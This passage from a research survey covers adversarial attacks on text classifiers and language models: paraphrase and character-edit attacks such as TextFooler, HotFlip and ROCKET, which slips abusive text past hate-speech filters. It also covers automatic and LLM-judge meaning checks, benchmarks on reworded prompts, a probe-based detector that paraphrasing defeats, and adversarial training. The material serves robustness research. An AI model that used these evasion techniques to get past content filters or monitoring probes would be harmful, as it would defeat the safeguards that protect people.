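| Attack | Iyyer and colleagues | Qi and colleagues | Kassem and Saad |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Back-translation | 68.1% | – | – |
| Network with target structure | 77.1% | 43% | 51.5% |
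| Style transfer | – | 49.5% | 32.2% |
| Trained paraphraser | – | – | 72% |

The same network's scores range from 43% to 77.1%, and the two later studies reach opposite conclusions about whether it beats style transfer. Chance explains some of this, since Kassem and Saad had people check only 31 to 36 rewrites per attack. The classifier may matter too. When a rewrite changes the sentiment, a good classifier changes its answer, and this counts as a successful attack. A better classifier makes fewer real mistakes, so rewrites that changed the meaning make up a larger share of the recorded successes. Iyyer and colleagues attacked a weaker classifier than the others did, which fits this explanation. If it is right, a validity score measured on one classifier can't be applied to a stronger one.

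### Why rewriting is hard to steer and to bound

An attack that edits words can use the result of every query. If replacing "rejected" lowers the classifier's score for the correct answer, the attack can keep that change and move on to the next word. Rewriting a sentence changes its structure, function words and vocabulary together, so a lower score doesn't show which change helped, and the next rewrite usually starts again from the original. Iyyer and colleagues chose their templates at random but suggested using the classifier's scores instead. *A Survey of Text Style Transfer* (2024) mentions a later attack that combines style transfer with an optimisation algorithm.

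Reinforcement learning steers the paraphraser towards rewrites that work on average across a dataset rather than for each input, and it needs many queries before the first attack. It can also fail to find an effective strategy, as it did when Kassem and Saad trained a paraphraser against one hate speech classifier.

Determining what a failed attack rules out is even harder. Word lists or an edit budget define exactly which texts the attacker may use. A paraphraser that picks words at random can produce almost any text, and retraining it changes which texts are likely. If 50 independent rewrites of a sentence all leave the answer unchanged, a tester can conclude with 95% confidence only that fewer than about 6% of *that paraphraser's* rewrites would change it, and one such rewrite is enough for an attacker.

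Fixed rules avoid this problem because each rule turns a sentence into exactly one new sentence, so a tester can try them all. Pure reordering also gives a finite number of results. The ten words of the example sentence, with "the" occurring twice, have 10!/2 = 1,814,400 possible orders. One method, Text-CRS, offers a guarantee for limited reordering. But nearly all of the possible orders are gibberish, and a classifier with a guarantee for every one of them would have to give the same answer for any order of the words. Pham and colleagues and Sinha and colleagues count that as a failure.

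## Checking that a changed text keeps its meaning

A wrong answer to a reworded text counts as a robustness failure only if the correct answer is still the same. The survey *Adversarial Attacks on Deep Learning Models in Natural Language Processing* (2019) makes this point and adds that few of the attacks it covers guarded against a change in the correct answer.

A change that preserves a text's meaning usually preserves its correct label, but not always. Morris, Lifland and colleagues (2020), in *Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language*, give the example of a classifier that distinguishes modern from Early Modern English, where replacing "why" with "wherefore" keeps a passage's meaning but may change the correct label. Conversely, a film review can lose several details and still be favourable. Chen, Gao and colleagues (2023), in *From Adversarial Arms Race to Model-centric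 Evaluation*, therefore call a changed text valid if the original label still applies and the part that determines the label keeps its meaning.

### Which operations need checking

Each operation can change the correct answer. A deletion can remove the deciding word, such as the "no" in "no pleasure". An insertion can add a negation or a new claim. Adding "time" to the end of the example sentence, for instance, makes the committee object to the time the proposal took, not its price. A reordering can swap who did what.

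Moradi and Samwald accepted typos, repeated words, wrong verb forms, changes of tense and reorderings without human review. Three annotators inspected the deletions, negations and synonym replacements. They kept the label if it still fitted, corrected it if another one fitted better, and discarded the text if it no longer made sense. This took about a minute per text, so Moradi and Samwald stopped at 200 usable texts per dataset.

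Twenty people also saw altered texts alongside the originals. They judged that 94% of the texts with typos, repetitions or changed verbs were understandable and had the same meaning. Of the texts with deletions, synonyms, negations or reorderings, they judged that only 39% still made sense and fitted the label, while 12% made sense but needed a different label and 49% no longer made sense. There are no separate figures for these four operations.

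Reordering was in the risky group in this study, although nobody inspected the reordered texts used to test the models. BERT's score for sorting questions by type fell from 90.4 to 74.5 when some words changed places. Part of that drop may come from questions that no longer made sense.

Changed texts that need a new label can still be useful for testing whether the model's answer changes with the meaning. *Generating Content-Preserving and Semantics-Flipping Adversarial Text* (2022) studies attacks that flip a text's meaning but keep the wording close to the original and leave the model's answer unchanged. When Moradi and Samwald added or removed negations in film reviews and corrected the labels, RoBERTa's accuracy fell from 94.0% to 83.9%.

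### What the automatic checks measure

An attack may try thousands of texts, far too many for people to inspect, so it needs automatic checks. The common ones treat length differently:

- **Share of words changed** is n/N, where n is the number of changed words and N the number of words in the original.
- **Word-by-word similarity** compares the embeddings u and v of the old and new word by their cosine, u·v / (‖u‖‖v‖), which is 1 if they point in the same direction. It needs a pair of words, so it suits replacement only.
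- **Word overlap** can use the longest common subsequence. One such measure, ROUGE-L, is 2L/(n + m) in its balanced form, for texts of n and m words with a common subsequence of L words.
- **Sentence-embedding similarity** also uses the cosine, but a model first turns each whole text into one list of numbers. The list always has the same length, so the texts can differ in length.
- **A grammar checker** counts the errors in each text and rejects a change that adds any.
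- **Entailment in both directions** asks whether each text follows from the other, whatever their lengths.

The table shows the checks' results for two changes to the example sentence. Inserting "not" before "because" reverses the answer, while moving the because-clause to the front leaves it unchanged. The results for the last three checks are expected, not measured.

| Check | "Not" inserted | Clause moved |
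| --- | --- | --- |
| Share of words changed, counted in edits | 10%: passes | 100%: rejected |
| Word-by-word similarity | No word to compare "not" with | Rejected, since it compares "committee" with "it" |
| ROUGE-L | 0.95: passes | 0.50: probably rejected |
| Sentence-embedding similarity | May pass | Probably passes |
| Grammar checker | Passes | Passes |
| Entailment in both directions | Should be rejected | Should pass |

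Word overlap, like edit distance, gives a better score to the "not" sentence, so no cutoff separates the two sentences correctly. A word-by-word similarity check misses the "not" if it covers only replaced words.

Similarity scores from sentence embeddings depend on the model that produces the embeddings. If the model only averages word embeddings, moving a clause gives a score of exactly 1, and adding or removing "not" probably gives a score nearly as high. Better models take account of order and context, but a single score still combines every kind of difference between the texts. Entailment is the right thing to test, but the classifiers that test for it also make mistakes. Sinha and colleagues found that RoBERTa often gave the same entailment label after the words were shuffled.

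*Say It Another Way* (Chataigner, Ma and colleagues, 2025) compared automatic checks with human judgements of 4,452 paraphrases by GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3.1. Changing the cutoff for ROUGE-L or for BERTScore, which compares texts through BERT's embeddings, made little difference to how well the filter matched the human judgements. Sentence-embedding similarity, with a cutoff of 0.75, was more useful. The full filter combined it with checks on fluency and on whether the paraphrase followed the instructions. Among the paraphrases this filter accepted, 93% of the changes to a formal style were valid, but only 43% of the switches between active and passive voice were.

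Some of this gap comes from a strict standard that counted a passive as invalid if it also contained a new synonym, even if it kept the meaning. The language models also often failed to make this change validly, with only 33% of GPT-4o's attempts and 39% of DeepSeek's counted as valid. The fluency check made the filter less accurate on paraphrases in African American English, possibly because the language model behind the check assigns that dialect low probability.

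Chen and colleagues found in 2023 that grammar errors, sentence similarity and fluency did not reliably separate valid from invalid texts. The degree of change separated them better, but the type of change also mattered a great deal. Annotators judged 50 successful attacks for each type and degree. When 5% of the words were changed, 44% of the synonym attacks and 100% of the inflection attacks were valid. Even when 80% of the words were changed, 98% of the inflection attacks were valid.

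For changes to whole sentences, the degree of change was one minus the sentence-embedding similarity between the original and changed texts. At a degree of 0.1, 94% of the texts with an irrelevant sentence added at the end were valid, compared with 28% of those rewritten with a new grammatical structure. An insertion can therefore be much more likely to produce a valid text than a rewrite with the same similarity score.

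### How stricter checks affect attack success

Morris and colleagues showed how much an attack's success can depend on its checks. They took texts that had fooled a classifier after TextFooler or an earlier attack, GeneticAttack, replaced some of the words. For each combination of attack and dataset, ten online workers rated each of 100 texts on whether the changes "preserve the original meaning", from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). The researchers wanted an average of at least 4, but TextFooler scored 3.28 and GeneticAttack 2.70. In one case, TextFooler had turned "a riveting and surprisingly romantic ride" into "a baffling and surprisingly sappy motorbike".

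The wording of the question put to raters matters. Morris and colleagues warn that people rate two sentences as "similar" when they share most of their words, even if the meanings differ. This mistake would raise the similarity rating of the "not" sentence.

They then used human ratings to choose stricter settings for TextFooler. They raised the minimum similarity between a word and its replacement from 0.5 to 0.9, set the minimum similarity between sentences at 0.98, and added a grammar checker. Average ratings rose to between 3.94 and 4.18 on the three datasets people judged. The table gives the share of attacks that succeeded against BERT, as a range over five datasets.

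| Checks | Success rate |
| --- | --- |
| TextFooler's original settings | 85.0–95.1% |
| All three stricter checks | 5.3–14.8% |
| Without the grammar checker | 5.8–15.4% |
| Without the sentence check | 22.9–45.0% |
| Without the word check | 52.9–87.1% |

Morris and colleagues conclude that models are relatively robust to word replacement when the replacements must preserve meaning and grammar. That is reasonable for the attacks they tested, but strict cutoffs probably also reject some good paraphrases, and a low attack success rate doesn't show whether models are robust to those. Some errors also remained, such as BERT switching its answer from negative to positive when "film" was changed to "films" in "Skip the film and buy the philip glass soundtrack cd".

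The results are hard to extend to other kinds of paraphrase. The word check made the most difference, and it can't assess an inserted word or a moved clause. The cutoff of 0.98 for sentences can't be reused either, because Morris and colleagues chose it using texts that had already passed the word check. A tester who allows insertions or reordering would need new human ratings to set a cutoff. Morris and colleagues did not test paraphrasers, which they treat as preserving meaning by definition, but human checks of Iyyer and colleagues' network showed that a paraphraser's output may not be a paraphrase.

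Automatic meaning checks are often models themselves, so whatever the cutoff, an attack that searches for texts they accept can exploit their errors as well as the classifier's. *Second-Order NLP Adversarial Examples* (2020) proposes attacking the checks directly to find out how easy their errors are to exploit.

### Do attackers need to stay close to the original?

In *Why Should Adversarial Perturbations be Imperceptible?*, Chen, Gao and colleagues (2022) argue that security tests need not limit how much a text changes or require it to be fluent. Someone posting abuse wants to get past a filter and still convey the abuse. The attacker has no reason to care whether readers notice odd spacing or a string of irrelevant words at the end.

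ROCKET is an attack built from simple tricks. It inserts spaces and stray characters, deletes, swaps or replaces letters, and adds distracting words at the start or end. It needs only the classifier's decisions, not its scores. On a hate speech dataset, it succeeded 72.4% of the time with about 19 queries per text, while TextFooler succeeded 10.4% of the time with about 78. Annotators rated how well the successful abusive texts kept their abusive meaning, on a scale with a maximum of 2. ROCKET scored 1.98, TextFooler 0.87 and BERT-Attack 0.35. ROCKET rarely worked on spam, with success rates of 1.1% and 6.5% on two datasets.

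This is a strong argument against using edit distance or fluency to decide which security attacks count, but not against checking meaning. Chen and colleagues put preserving the harmful meaning among their top priorities, along with fooling the classifier and using few queries. They also accept that fluency can matter, for instance because people are more likely to respond to a natural-looking spam email. Morris and colleagues also say the requirements depend on the situation: someone disguising a plagiarised essay needs correct grammar, but people who download a pirated document may not mind obvious alterations.

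Mostly the same researchers partly returned to small changes in their 2023 paper, because heavily altered texts were more often invalid. They measure robustness at several degrees of change and combine the scores θ₁, …, θₙ, ordered from the largest degree to the smallest, by

V₁ = θ₁ and Vₜ = βVₜ₋₁ + (1 − β)θₜ.

With β set to 0.5, the score for the smallest change makes up half of the final result. Small changes matter here only as a rough sign that the label still applies.

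### Language models as judges

Large language models can compare texts of any length and take instructions about what counts as the same meaning. Evidence from 2026 suggests that they are useful for screening ordinary paraphrases, but the evidence is weaker for texts that an attack has selected.

*Same Question, Different Answers* (2026) used language models and an entailment check to filter paraphrased questions. Five annotators checked paraphrases that had passed, and their agreement that the meaning was unchanged was above 92% on all four datasets. This is good evidence that few bad paraphrases got through, but it doesn't show how many good ones the filter removed.

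In *Brittlebench*, Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026) changed 2,400 questions with typos, deletions of common words, and merging or splitting of words, then had GPT-5 judge whether each question still had the same answer and all the information needed to reach it. GPT-5 found only five failures, some caused by splitting "greater than" or deleting "of" or "to". On a sample that three experts also judged, it agreed with them 94% of the time. But a judge that approves nearly everything will agree with people whenever most texts are fine. GPT-5 flagged so few texts that most of the remaining 6% were probably cases where the experts flagged a problem and GPT-5 did not.

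For full paraphrases, GPT-4o both wrote the texts and judged them. Its scores on a five-point scale matched the rounded average of three experts 83.3% of the time, with a weighted kappa of 0.678. However, its ranking of the paraphrases correlated with the experts' at only 0.447. About 98% of the experts' ratings were 4 or 5, which left little variation to rank. The test also included some deliberately bad paraphrases, which are easier to recognise than subtle changes of meaning.

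In *How Well Do LLMs Reason with Noisy Evidence?* (2026), Qwen2.5 models scored how closely the answers in sets of five agreed in meaning. Their scores matched those of two experts in 66 of 100 cases and were within one point in 91. An error of one point matters little for an average over many texts, but it could change whether a single attack counts.

Attacked texts are harder to judge. In *LBA* (2026), GPT-4o labelled film reviews altered by five attacks on BERT and scored between 61% and 66%, compared with 91.5% on the originals. Either the attacks had changed the sentiment of many reviews, or they had fooled GPT-4o as well as BERT, and the scores alone can't show which. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) found a similar problem when language models judge whether a model's output is harmful. Measured against 6,442 human-checked labels, the judges did only slightly better than chance on average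 in attack settings.

Negation is a particular concern. In *How Do LLMs Change Predictions Under Negation?* (2026), eight models, including GPT-5.6 Luna and Claude Sonnet 5, answered prompts with and without a negation. Depending on the model, the answer changed in only 28.9% to 62.6% of cases. In the rest, the model repeated an answer that the negation should have ruled out. Comparing two sentences side by side may be easier than answering such prompts, so these figures don't show a judge's error rate, but they are a good reason to measure it, for example by including pairs such as the "not" sentence and the moved clause among the texts the judge assesses.

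## Tests of large language models on reworded prompts

A prompt for a large language model usually combines an instruction with a text or question, so testers have more to reword than with a classifier. A prompt might contain the example sentence and then ask, "Was cost the reason for the rejection? Answer yes or no." A tester can reword the sentence, the question or the permitted answers, for instance by replacing "yes or no" with "true or false".

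Rewording the input sentence in a prompt is much like attacking a classifier. Rewording the instruction tests whether the model recognises the task, and it can also change the form of a correct answer. If the model answers "True" and the scoring program accepts only "yes", the program will mark a correct answer wrong. A lower score after rewording can therefore come from the model, the scoring, or a paraphrase that changed the question.

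### Average, worst case and search

Suppose a tester has N questions and K + 1 wordings of each, namely the original and K paraphrases. Let c(q, k) be 1 if the model answers wording k of question q correctly, and 0 if it doesn't. Then

average accuracy = Σ_q Σ_k c(q, k) / (N(K + 1)),

worst-case accuracy = Σ_q min_k c(q, k) / N.

Average accuracy can stay the same while many answers change, for example if rewording makes ten correct answers wrong and ten wrong answers correct. Worst-case accuracy counts a question only if the model answers every wording correctly, so adding wordings can lower it but never raise it. If each answer has an independent 5% chance of being wrong, average accuracy is 95%, but if each question has six wordings, the model answers all of them correctly for only about 74% of questions. A worst-case figure is therefore hard to interpret without the number of wordings.

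An adversarial search uses a model's errors to find wordings that cause more of them. In *Hallucination-R1*, Yu, Wu and colleagues (2026) trained a paraphraser this way and tested it on questions from one dataset that GPT-5 had answered correctly. GPT-5 got 9.9% of these questions wrong when each was paraphrased once. When each was paraphrased five times, it got at least one version wrong for 26.0% of the questions.

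Some studies instead report consistency, the share of questions a model answers the same way in every wording, whether or not the answer is correct. A model that always chooses option 1 is therefore perfectly consistent.

Language models often choose their words partly at random, so the same prompt can produce different answers. Unless testers turn this randomness off, they need to run the original prompt several times to measure how much the answers vary without rewording.

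### Prompts altered by paraphrase type

*Paraphrase Types Elicit Prompt Engineering Capabilities* (Wahle, Ruas and colleagues, 2024) reports the most detailed test of individual paraphrase types. The test used 120 tasks from a public collection, five from each of 24 families such as summarisation and sentiment analysis, with 200 inputs per task. A version of GPT-3.5 trained on the ETPC corpus rewrote each instruction in 26 ways, one for each paraphrase type. Five models then did every task with the original instruction and all 26 rewrites, for a total of 3.24 million runs.

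The 26 types fall into six groups. The table shows how scores changed compared with the original instruction across all five models. The averages weight each of the 24 published family results equally.

| Group | Main types | Average change | Lowest and highest family |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Morphology | Inflection, word class, modal verbs | +9.6% | −5.0%, +26.0% |
| Lexicon | Synonyms, spelling, format | +0.9% | −7.0%, +10.8% |
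| Lexico-syntax | Converses, negated opposites, compact or spelt-out wording | +1.2% | −6.5%, +11.8% |
| Syntax | Passive, ellipsis, subordination | −0.4% | −17.2%, +9.4% |
| Discourse | Punctuation, reported speech, sentence structure | −1.1% | −12.2%, +8.7% |
| Others | Addition or deletion, change of order, identical text, non-paraphrases | +2.3% | −15.3%, +25.1% |

Morphology, which includes changes such as "should" to "must", has the highest score in 17 of the 24 families. But in the median gains that Wahle and colleagues also report, lexicon ranks first with 1.26%, followed by syntax with 1.19%. In nine families, LLaMA 3 70B shows a change of exactly 0.0% for every group except morphology, even though the "others" group includes rewrites that aren't paraphrases at all. It is unclear why only morphology would have an effect there, so the ranking of the groups is doubtful.

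The grouping is also unhelpful for comparing edit operations, because "others" combines addition, deletion and reordering with unchanged instructions and ones with a different meaning. The group labels are unreliable too, because GPT-3.5 trained on ETPC often fails to produce the requested paraphrase type, as Meier and colleagues found.

### What counts as a gain

The best-known figures from this study are the potential gains for each model: 13.4% for Gemma 7B, 6.7% for Mixtral 8x7B, 6.3% for Command R+, 5.5% for LLaMA 3 8B and 2.8% for LLaMA 3 70B. For each input, Wahle and colleagues took the median score of only the rewrites that scored higher than the original instruction, then averaged these medians over all inputs. With 26 attempts, some will probably score higher by chance, so the figures don't show what a user should expect from rewording an instruction.

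In one published example, LLaMA 3 8B had to summarise a review of cat food in a few words. The reference answer was apparently "Great Value", and with the original instruction the model wrote "Good Value Cat Food". Wahle and colleagues scored answers by ROUGE-L word overlap, which gives this answer 2 × 1/(2 + 4) = 0.33. The example counts as a large gain because nine rewrites of the instruction scored higher, with a median of 0.67, even though 15 scored lower and the average over all 26 was about 0.27, below the original score.

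ROUGE-L also penalises good answers that use different words from the reference answer. "Kittens loved the food" scored 0, although it could be a reasonable summary of a favourable review. The rewrite meant to leave the instruction unchanged also led to a score of 0, compared with 0.33 for the original. Either the paraphraser changed the instruction, or randomness in the model's output changed the answer. Wahle and colleagues varied the randomness for LLaMA 3 70B on two kinds of task and found most of the gains when it was low, but they couldn't rule out chance entirely.

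### Model size and prompt length

In the study's only comparison within a model family, the potential gain was about twice as large for the 8-billion-parameter version of LLaMA 3 as for the 70-billion one. Across families, size did not reliably predict sensitivity to rewording. The largest model, Command R+ with 104 billion parameters, was the most sensitive, with an average standard deviation of 0.16, while the two LLaMA models averaged 0.05.

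The same kind of change can also help one model and harm another. Morphology changes raised Command R+'s summarisation score by 23.6% but lowered the scores of LLaMA 3 8B and Gemma 7B by about 16%. With the best wording for every input, LLaMA 3 8B could gain 21.1% and overtake the 70B version, but finding that wording requires knowing which answers score best.

Wahle and colleagues list prompt length among the factors they controlled for, but they did not hold it fixed. They measured the change in length as |N₁ − N₂|, where N₁ and N₂ are the numbers of tokens in the two instructions, and calculated its correlation with the scores of LLaMA 3 70B. The average correlation was 0.02, and the highest for any task family was 0.14, for question answering. This is evidence against a strong general effect of length. However, the measure is the same whether five tokens are added or removed, so a benefit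 from longer prompts and a harm from shorter ones could cancel out.

The examples include both shorter and longer prompts that improved scores. Shortening "Your task is to generate a headline" to "Generate a headline" raised a score from 0.60 to 0.67, while asking for a "concise headline" raised it to 0.78. Adding "concise" lengthens the instruction by one word but also adds a requirement, which may be why the score rose. To isolate the effect of length, a tester would need to compare rewrites with the same meaning and type of change but different token counts.

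### Benchmarks with paraphrased questions

Lunardi, Della Mea and colleagues (2025) reworded the questions instead of the instruction in *On Robustness and Reliability of Benchmark-Based Evaluation of LLMs*. They used six multiple-choice benchmarks, including MMLU, which covers 57 subjects. GPT-4o mini wrote five paraphrases of each of about 53,000 questions, and 34 models answered the originals and the paraphrases. The answer options and their order stayed the same.

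On average, models gave at least two different answers across the six wordings for 15% to 30% of the questions, depending on the benchmark. Most models were also less accurate on the paraphrased questions. On MMLU, 28 of the 34 models scored above their usual range for paraphrased questions when given the original wording, five scored within it, and one scored below it. Rankings barely changed, with a rank correlation (Kendall's τ) above 0.9 on every benchmark. Scores on the original questions were therefore a good guide to which model was better, but they probably overstated most models' accuracy on other wordings.

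Accuracy and consistency were positively correlated (0.79) among models with more than about 15 billion parameters, but negatively correlated (−0.51) among smaller models. Six models had nearly identical accuracies on every benchmark, all between 22% and 27%. This suggests that they chose the same option number each time, which would make their answers consistent even when they were wrong.

Lunardi and colleagues suggest that models may have seen some of the original questions during training, so part of the drop may come from losing the benefit of memorisation. More models tended to do worse on paraphrases of older benchmarks, which fits this explanation, but the correlation was weak (−0.33) and not significant with only six benchmarks.

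Some paraphrases may also have changed the question, and the researchers did not check them by hand. They took it as a good sign that models gave more distinct answers as the number of paraphrases grew, but faulty paraphrases would also increase the number of distinct answers. They also instructed GPT-4o mini to complete sentence fragments "in a natural way". This is risky for HellaSwag, a benchmark in which models choose the right continuation of a text, because a completed fragment may no longer fit any of the options.

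### Changing words or changing structure

*Same Meaning, Different Scores* (2026) compares changes of vocabulary with changes of structure, which neither of the earlier studies cleanly separates. A LLaMA model changed the vocabulary by replacing words with synonyms. The structural changes included turning active sentences into passive ones, moving clauses to the end, and moving question words, as in "The committee rejected what?" and "What did the committee reject?"

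The table shows the results for Mistral Large, a 2024 model. SQuAD contains questions about short passages, and AMEGA scores answers out of 50 for how well they follow guidelines. The changes are absolute values, so they don't show whether the score rose or fell.

| Test | Original score | Lexical change | Structural change |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| MMLU, accuracy | 80.0 | 9.4 | 2.0 |
| SQuAD, exact match | 87.0 | 3.8 | 1.8 |
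| SQuAD, similarity in meaning | 96.6 | 1.0 | 1.2 |
| AMEGA | 34.9 | 2.4 | 1.1 |

Synonyms had a larger effect than restructuring on three of the four measures. On MMLU, part of the difference may come from poor paraphrases, since exam questions contain technical terms that have no exact synonym. On SQuAD, synonyms had about twice the effect of restructuring when the answer had to match exactly, but a slightly smaller effect than restructuring when the scoring allowed for different words with a similar meaning.

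For longer prompts, the order of the information may matter more than its wording. *SCHEDBench* (2026) tests whether models can produce schedules that respect a list of constraints. Rewording the problem's vocabulary and syntax changed the violation rate by a median of 0.031 across models. For most models, the change was close to the variation between repeated runs, and only Llama 4 Maverick clearly exceeded it. Shuffling the constraints changed the median rate by 0.116 for Llama 4 Maverick, 0.091 for Llama 3.3 70B and 0.072 for Claude Haiku 4.5. All three changes were larger than expected from repeated runs, although repeated runs alone produced changes of 0.045 to 0.075.

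In *Linear Separability of Activation Representations after Supervised Fine-Tuning on Incorrect Responses*, Zolfaghari (2026) tested how rewording affects a detector that reads a model's internal activations. For each of five models with 1.4 to 9 billion parameters, Zolfaghari trained one version on correct answers and another on plausible but wrong ones. A simple classifier, called a probe, then learned to tell from the activations which version had produced them. The probe's score, the AUC, is the probability that it ranks a random example from one version above a random example from the other, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

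In the original wording, the probes reached an AUC of at least 0.9997. On paraphrases of 106 questions, they fell to between 0.52 and 0.59. The kind of paraphrase hardly mattered:

| Kind of paraphrase | Lowest AUC | Highest AUC |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Lexical | 0.529 | 0.587 |
| Structural | 0.530 | 0.593 |
| Back-translation | 0.524 | 0.579 |

Zolfaghari concludes that the probes depend on the surface wording of the questions. But for four of the five models, the same probes scored at least 0.99 on MMLU questions, which are worded completely differently. A probe that depended on the wording of its training questions should have failed there too, so something else about the paraphrase test may have caused the drop. The experiment measures how well a detector works, not whether the models give the same answers to reworded questions.

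### Is the model sensitive, or the scoring?

Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Flaw or Artifact?*, argue that much of the reported prompt sensitivity comes from how researchers score answers. They tested seven models on six benchmarks with 12 prompt templates, which kept the questions the same but varied the wording of the instruction, the option labels and the requested answer format.

Evaluators often score multiple-choice questions by taking the option label to which the model assigns the highest probability, regardless of what it would write. This can go wrong when the model would start its answer with something other than a label. On ARC-Challenge, a set of science questions, changing the labels from "A:" to "(1)" reversed the ranking of four models under this method.

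When another language model judged whether the written answers matched the correct ones, most of the variation disappeared. The standard deviation of Gemma 2's accuracy across the templates fell from 0.28 to 0.005. For the four models that could be scored both ways, the average rank correlation between templates rose from 0.30 to 0.92. On MATH, a set of mathematics problems, a program that recognised equivalent expressions gave the same rank correlation as the judge, 0.96.

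This is strong evidence that poor scoring can make a model's accuracy look much less stable than it is, but it doesn't show that individual answers are stable. People also checked the answers to 50 questions per benchmark, and correctness changed with at least one of the 12 templates for 27% of the questions. On GPQA Diamond, a set of very difficult science questions, this happened for 48%. The models always chose the most probable next token, so sampling randomness is an unlikely explanation. Hua and colleagues describe the variation as minimal, which is reasonable for average accuracy but not for someone who needs the right answer to a particular question.

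Hua and colleagues' criticism is a serious problem for Wahle and colleagues' results on tasks such as summarisation, because ROUGE-L can give a low score to a good answer in different words. It matters less for Lunardi and colleagues, who also used token probabilities but kept the instruction and option labels fixed. A reworded question could still make a model less likely to start its answer with a number, but the mismatch they describe comes mainly from changing the template.

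A language model used as a judge can also be sensitive to how its prompt is worded. *Prompt Lottery in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) found that paraphrasing the judge's instructions could change its verdicts and sometimes reverse the ranking of the models it assessed. The verdicts varied more than those of human annotators, and combining results from several wordings made them much more stable. Hua and colleagues repeated one benchmark with a different judge and got similar results, but they did not test paraphrases of the judge's instructions. Their judge checked whether answers matched known correct ones, which is easier than many judging tasks, and human annotators largely agreed with it.

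*JudgeSense* (2026), a benchmark of 880 items with two wordings of the judge's instructions, points out that a judge can also give different verdicts on exactly the same prompt. Simply counting disagreements between two wordings therefore overstates the effect of rewording.

### Models released in 2026

The best evidence on recent models comes from *When Protection Overrides Consequences* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2026), which studied a different question. The paper tested how often models would attend first to a person or animal facing little risk when an object was about to be damaged. In one example, a dog is standing in shallow water beside an e-book reader that has just fallen in.

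To check whether the wording mattered, the researchers had Gemini 3.8 Flash rewrite all 285 prompts. Two other language models rejected any rewrite that changed the meaning, dropped a constraint, sounded unnatural or barely changed the wording, which left 262. The researchers read 50 of these and found no changes in meaning. Four models then answered each rewrite four times. The table shows the change, in percentage points, in how often the models chose the person or animal.

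| Model | Change | 95% confidence interval |
| --- | --- | --- |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | −2.96 | −6.30 to +0.28 |
| GLM 5.3 Flash | +2.10 | −4.82 to +9.06 |
| Kimi K3 | −1.05 | −5.64 to +3.78 |
| Jev 1.13 | −5.63 | −22.27 to +9.78 |

None of these shifts is statistically reliable. For DeepSeek V4 Pro and Kimi K3, the intervals make a change of more than about six points unlikely. For Jev 1.13, the data are compatible with a drop of 22 points, so the result is inconclusive. The figures are averages, so changes in opposite directions on individual prompts could cancel out. The figures also measure a preference, and accuracy on questions with a correct answer may respond differently.

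The rewrites mixed changes of vocabulary, order and sentence structure, so they can't show which type of change matters. There appear to be no published tests that separately measure the effects of meaning-preserving insertions, deletions and reorderings on models released in 2026. The negation tests described earlier included models from 2026, but they tested whether the answer changes when it should. A comparison by type of change should be fairly easy to run with a tool such as *perturber* (2026), which has separate settings for new vocabulary, restructured grammar and wordier phrasing.

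## Training models on edited and paraphrased text

If a classifier fails on "Because it cost too much, the committee rejected the proposal", its developer can add that sentence to the training data with the correct label. Many methods build on this idea but differ in which altered texts they use. A model that has learned to handle replaced words may still fail when words are added, dropped or moved.

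### Two ways to train on altered text

Ordinary training adjusts a model's parameters θ to reduce a loss L(x, y, θ), which measures how wrong the model is on a text x with the correct label y. Data augmentation trains the same way but adds altered copies of the training texts, which keep the original labels. The alterations may be random edits, synonym substitutions, or paraphrases of the whole text by a language model.

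Adversarial training instead looks for the altered copies that the model finds hardest. If R(x) is the set of permitted versions of x, the aim is to find

min_θ E [ max_{z ∈ R(x)} L(z, y, θ) ],

where E is the average over the training examples. Each training step has three parts:

1. Attack the current model on a batch of texts.
2. For each text, keep the version with the highest loss that the attack found.
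3. Adjust the parameters to reduce the loss on these versions, often together with the loss on the originals.

The attack has to be fast because it runs at every training step. A common choice is HotFlip, which uses the gradient to estimate which token swap would raise the loss most, so it doesn't need to run the model on every candidate.

A variant that takes less compute slightly changes the embeddings instead of the words. It can't add or remove tokens because the number of embeddings is fixed. *Small Data, Big Noise* (2026) found that most word edits stayed within the region this training covers around the original sentence, but many character edits fell outside it because deleting a letter can split a word into different tokens. The paper's solution is to also search all single-character variants of each sentence.

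Both approaches need a reliable way to check whether an altered text keeps its original meaning. An altered text with the wrong label causes one false failure in a test, but training on many sentences with an added "not" and an unchanged label would teach the model to ignore "not".

### Does training on one operation protect against another?

*Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models* (2026) notes that adversarial training strengthens a model against the types of attack it trained on. Tamber, Oyarhoseini and Lin (2026), in *Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models*, tested how far this protection extends. One of their models was a reranker, which sorts search results by relevance. They trained versions of it on different kinds of altered text and attacked each version in several ways.

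In two of the attacks, the attacker edited an irrelevant passage for up to 512 steps to make it rank first. One of these, "simple edits", inserted, deleted or swapped characters, or duplicated, deleted or swapped words. The other, "token swaps", replaced tokens using HotFlip. A third attack inserted an unrelated sentence into a relevant passage and succeeded if the passage's score rose. The table shows how often the attacks succeeded.

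| Extra training | Simple edits | Token swaps | Inserted sentence |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 94.2% | 97.9% | 21.1% |
| Simple edits | 75.6% | 95.2% | 23.0% |
| Token swaps | 85.2% | 88.3% | 21.8% |
| Inserted text | 96.2% | 100% | 0.2% |
| Paraphrases | 95.9% | 98.3% | 21.1% |
| Combination without paraphrases | 80.8% | 94.5% | 0.3% |

Training on token swaps did not protect models against inserted sentences. Training on inserted text almost eliminated that weakness but did not help against token swaps. Attack success rates understate some of the gains because the attacker had so many steps. For example, training on token swaps raised the average number of steps an attack needed from 62 to 178, counting failed attacks as 512 steps. Protection transferred better in reward models, which score chatbot answers. Training them on inserted text lowered the success rate of simple edits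 from 93.3% to 85.0%.

Paraphrase training encouraged the model to give a passage and its paraphrase similar scores. Tamber and colleagues left it out of the combination because it helped little. However, none of their attacks paraphrased a passage, so the experiment doesn't show whether paraphrase training protects against paraphrases. They also didn't test harmless insertions such as "So".

Joshi and He (2021), in *An Investigation of the (In)effectiveness of Counterfactually Augmented Data*, compared individual operations more directly, but their edits changed the correct answer. They trained RoBERTa on 1,400 entailment examples. The baseline used only ordinary examples, while in the other versions half were edited copies. The table shows accuracy in per cent on examples with each kind of edit.

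| Edits in training | Replaced words | Inserted words | Deleted words |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 75.2 | 74.9 | 65.8 |
| Replaced words | 79.7 | 68.6 | 61.8 |
| Inserted words | 67.8 | 79.3 | 69.8 |
| Replaced phrases | 77.1 | 76.4 | 70.2 |

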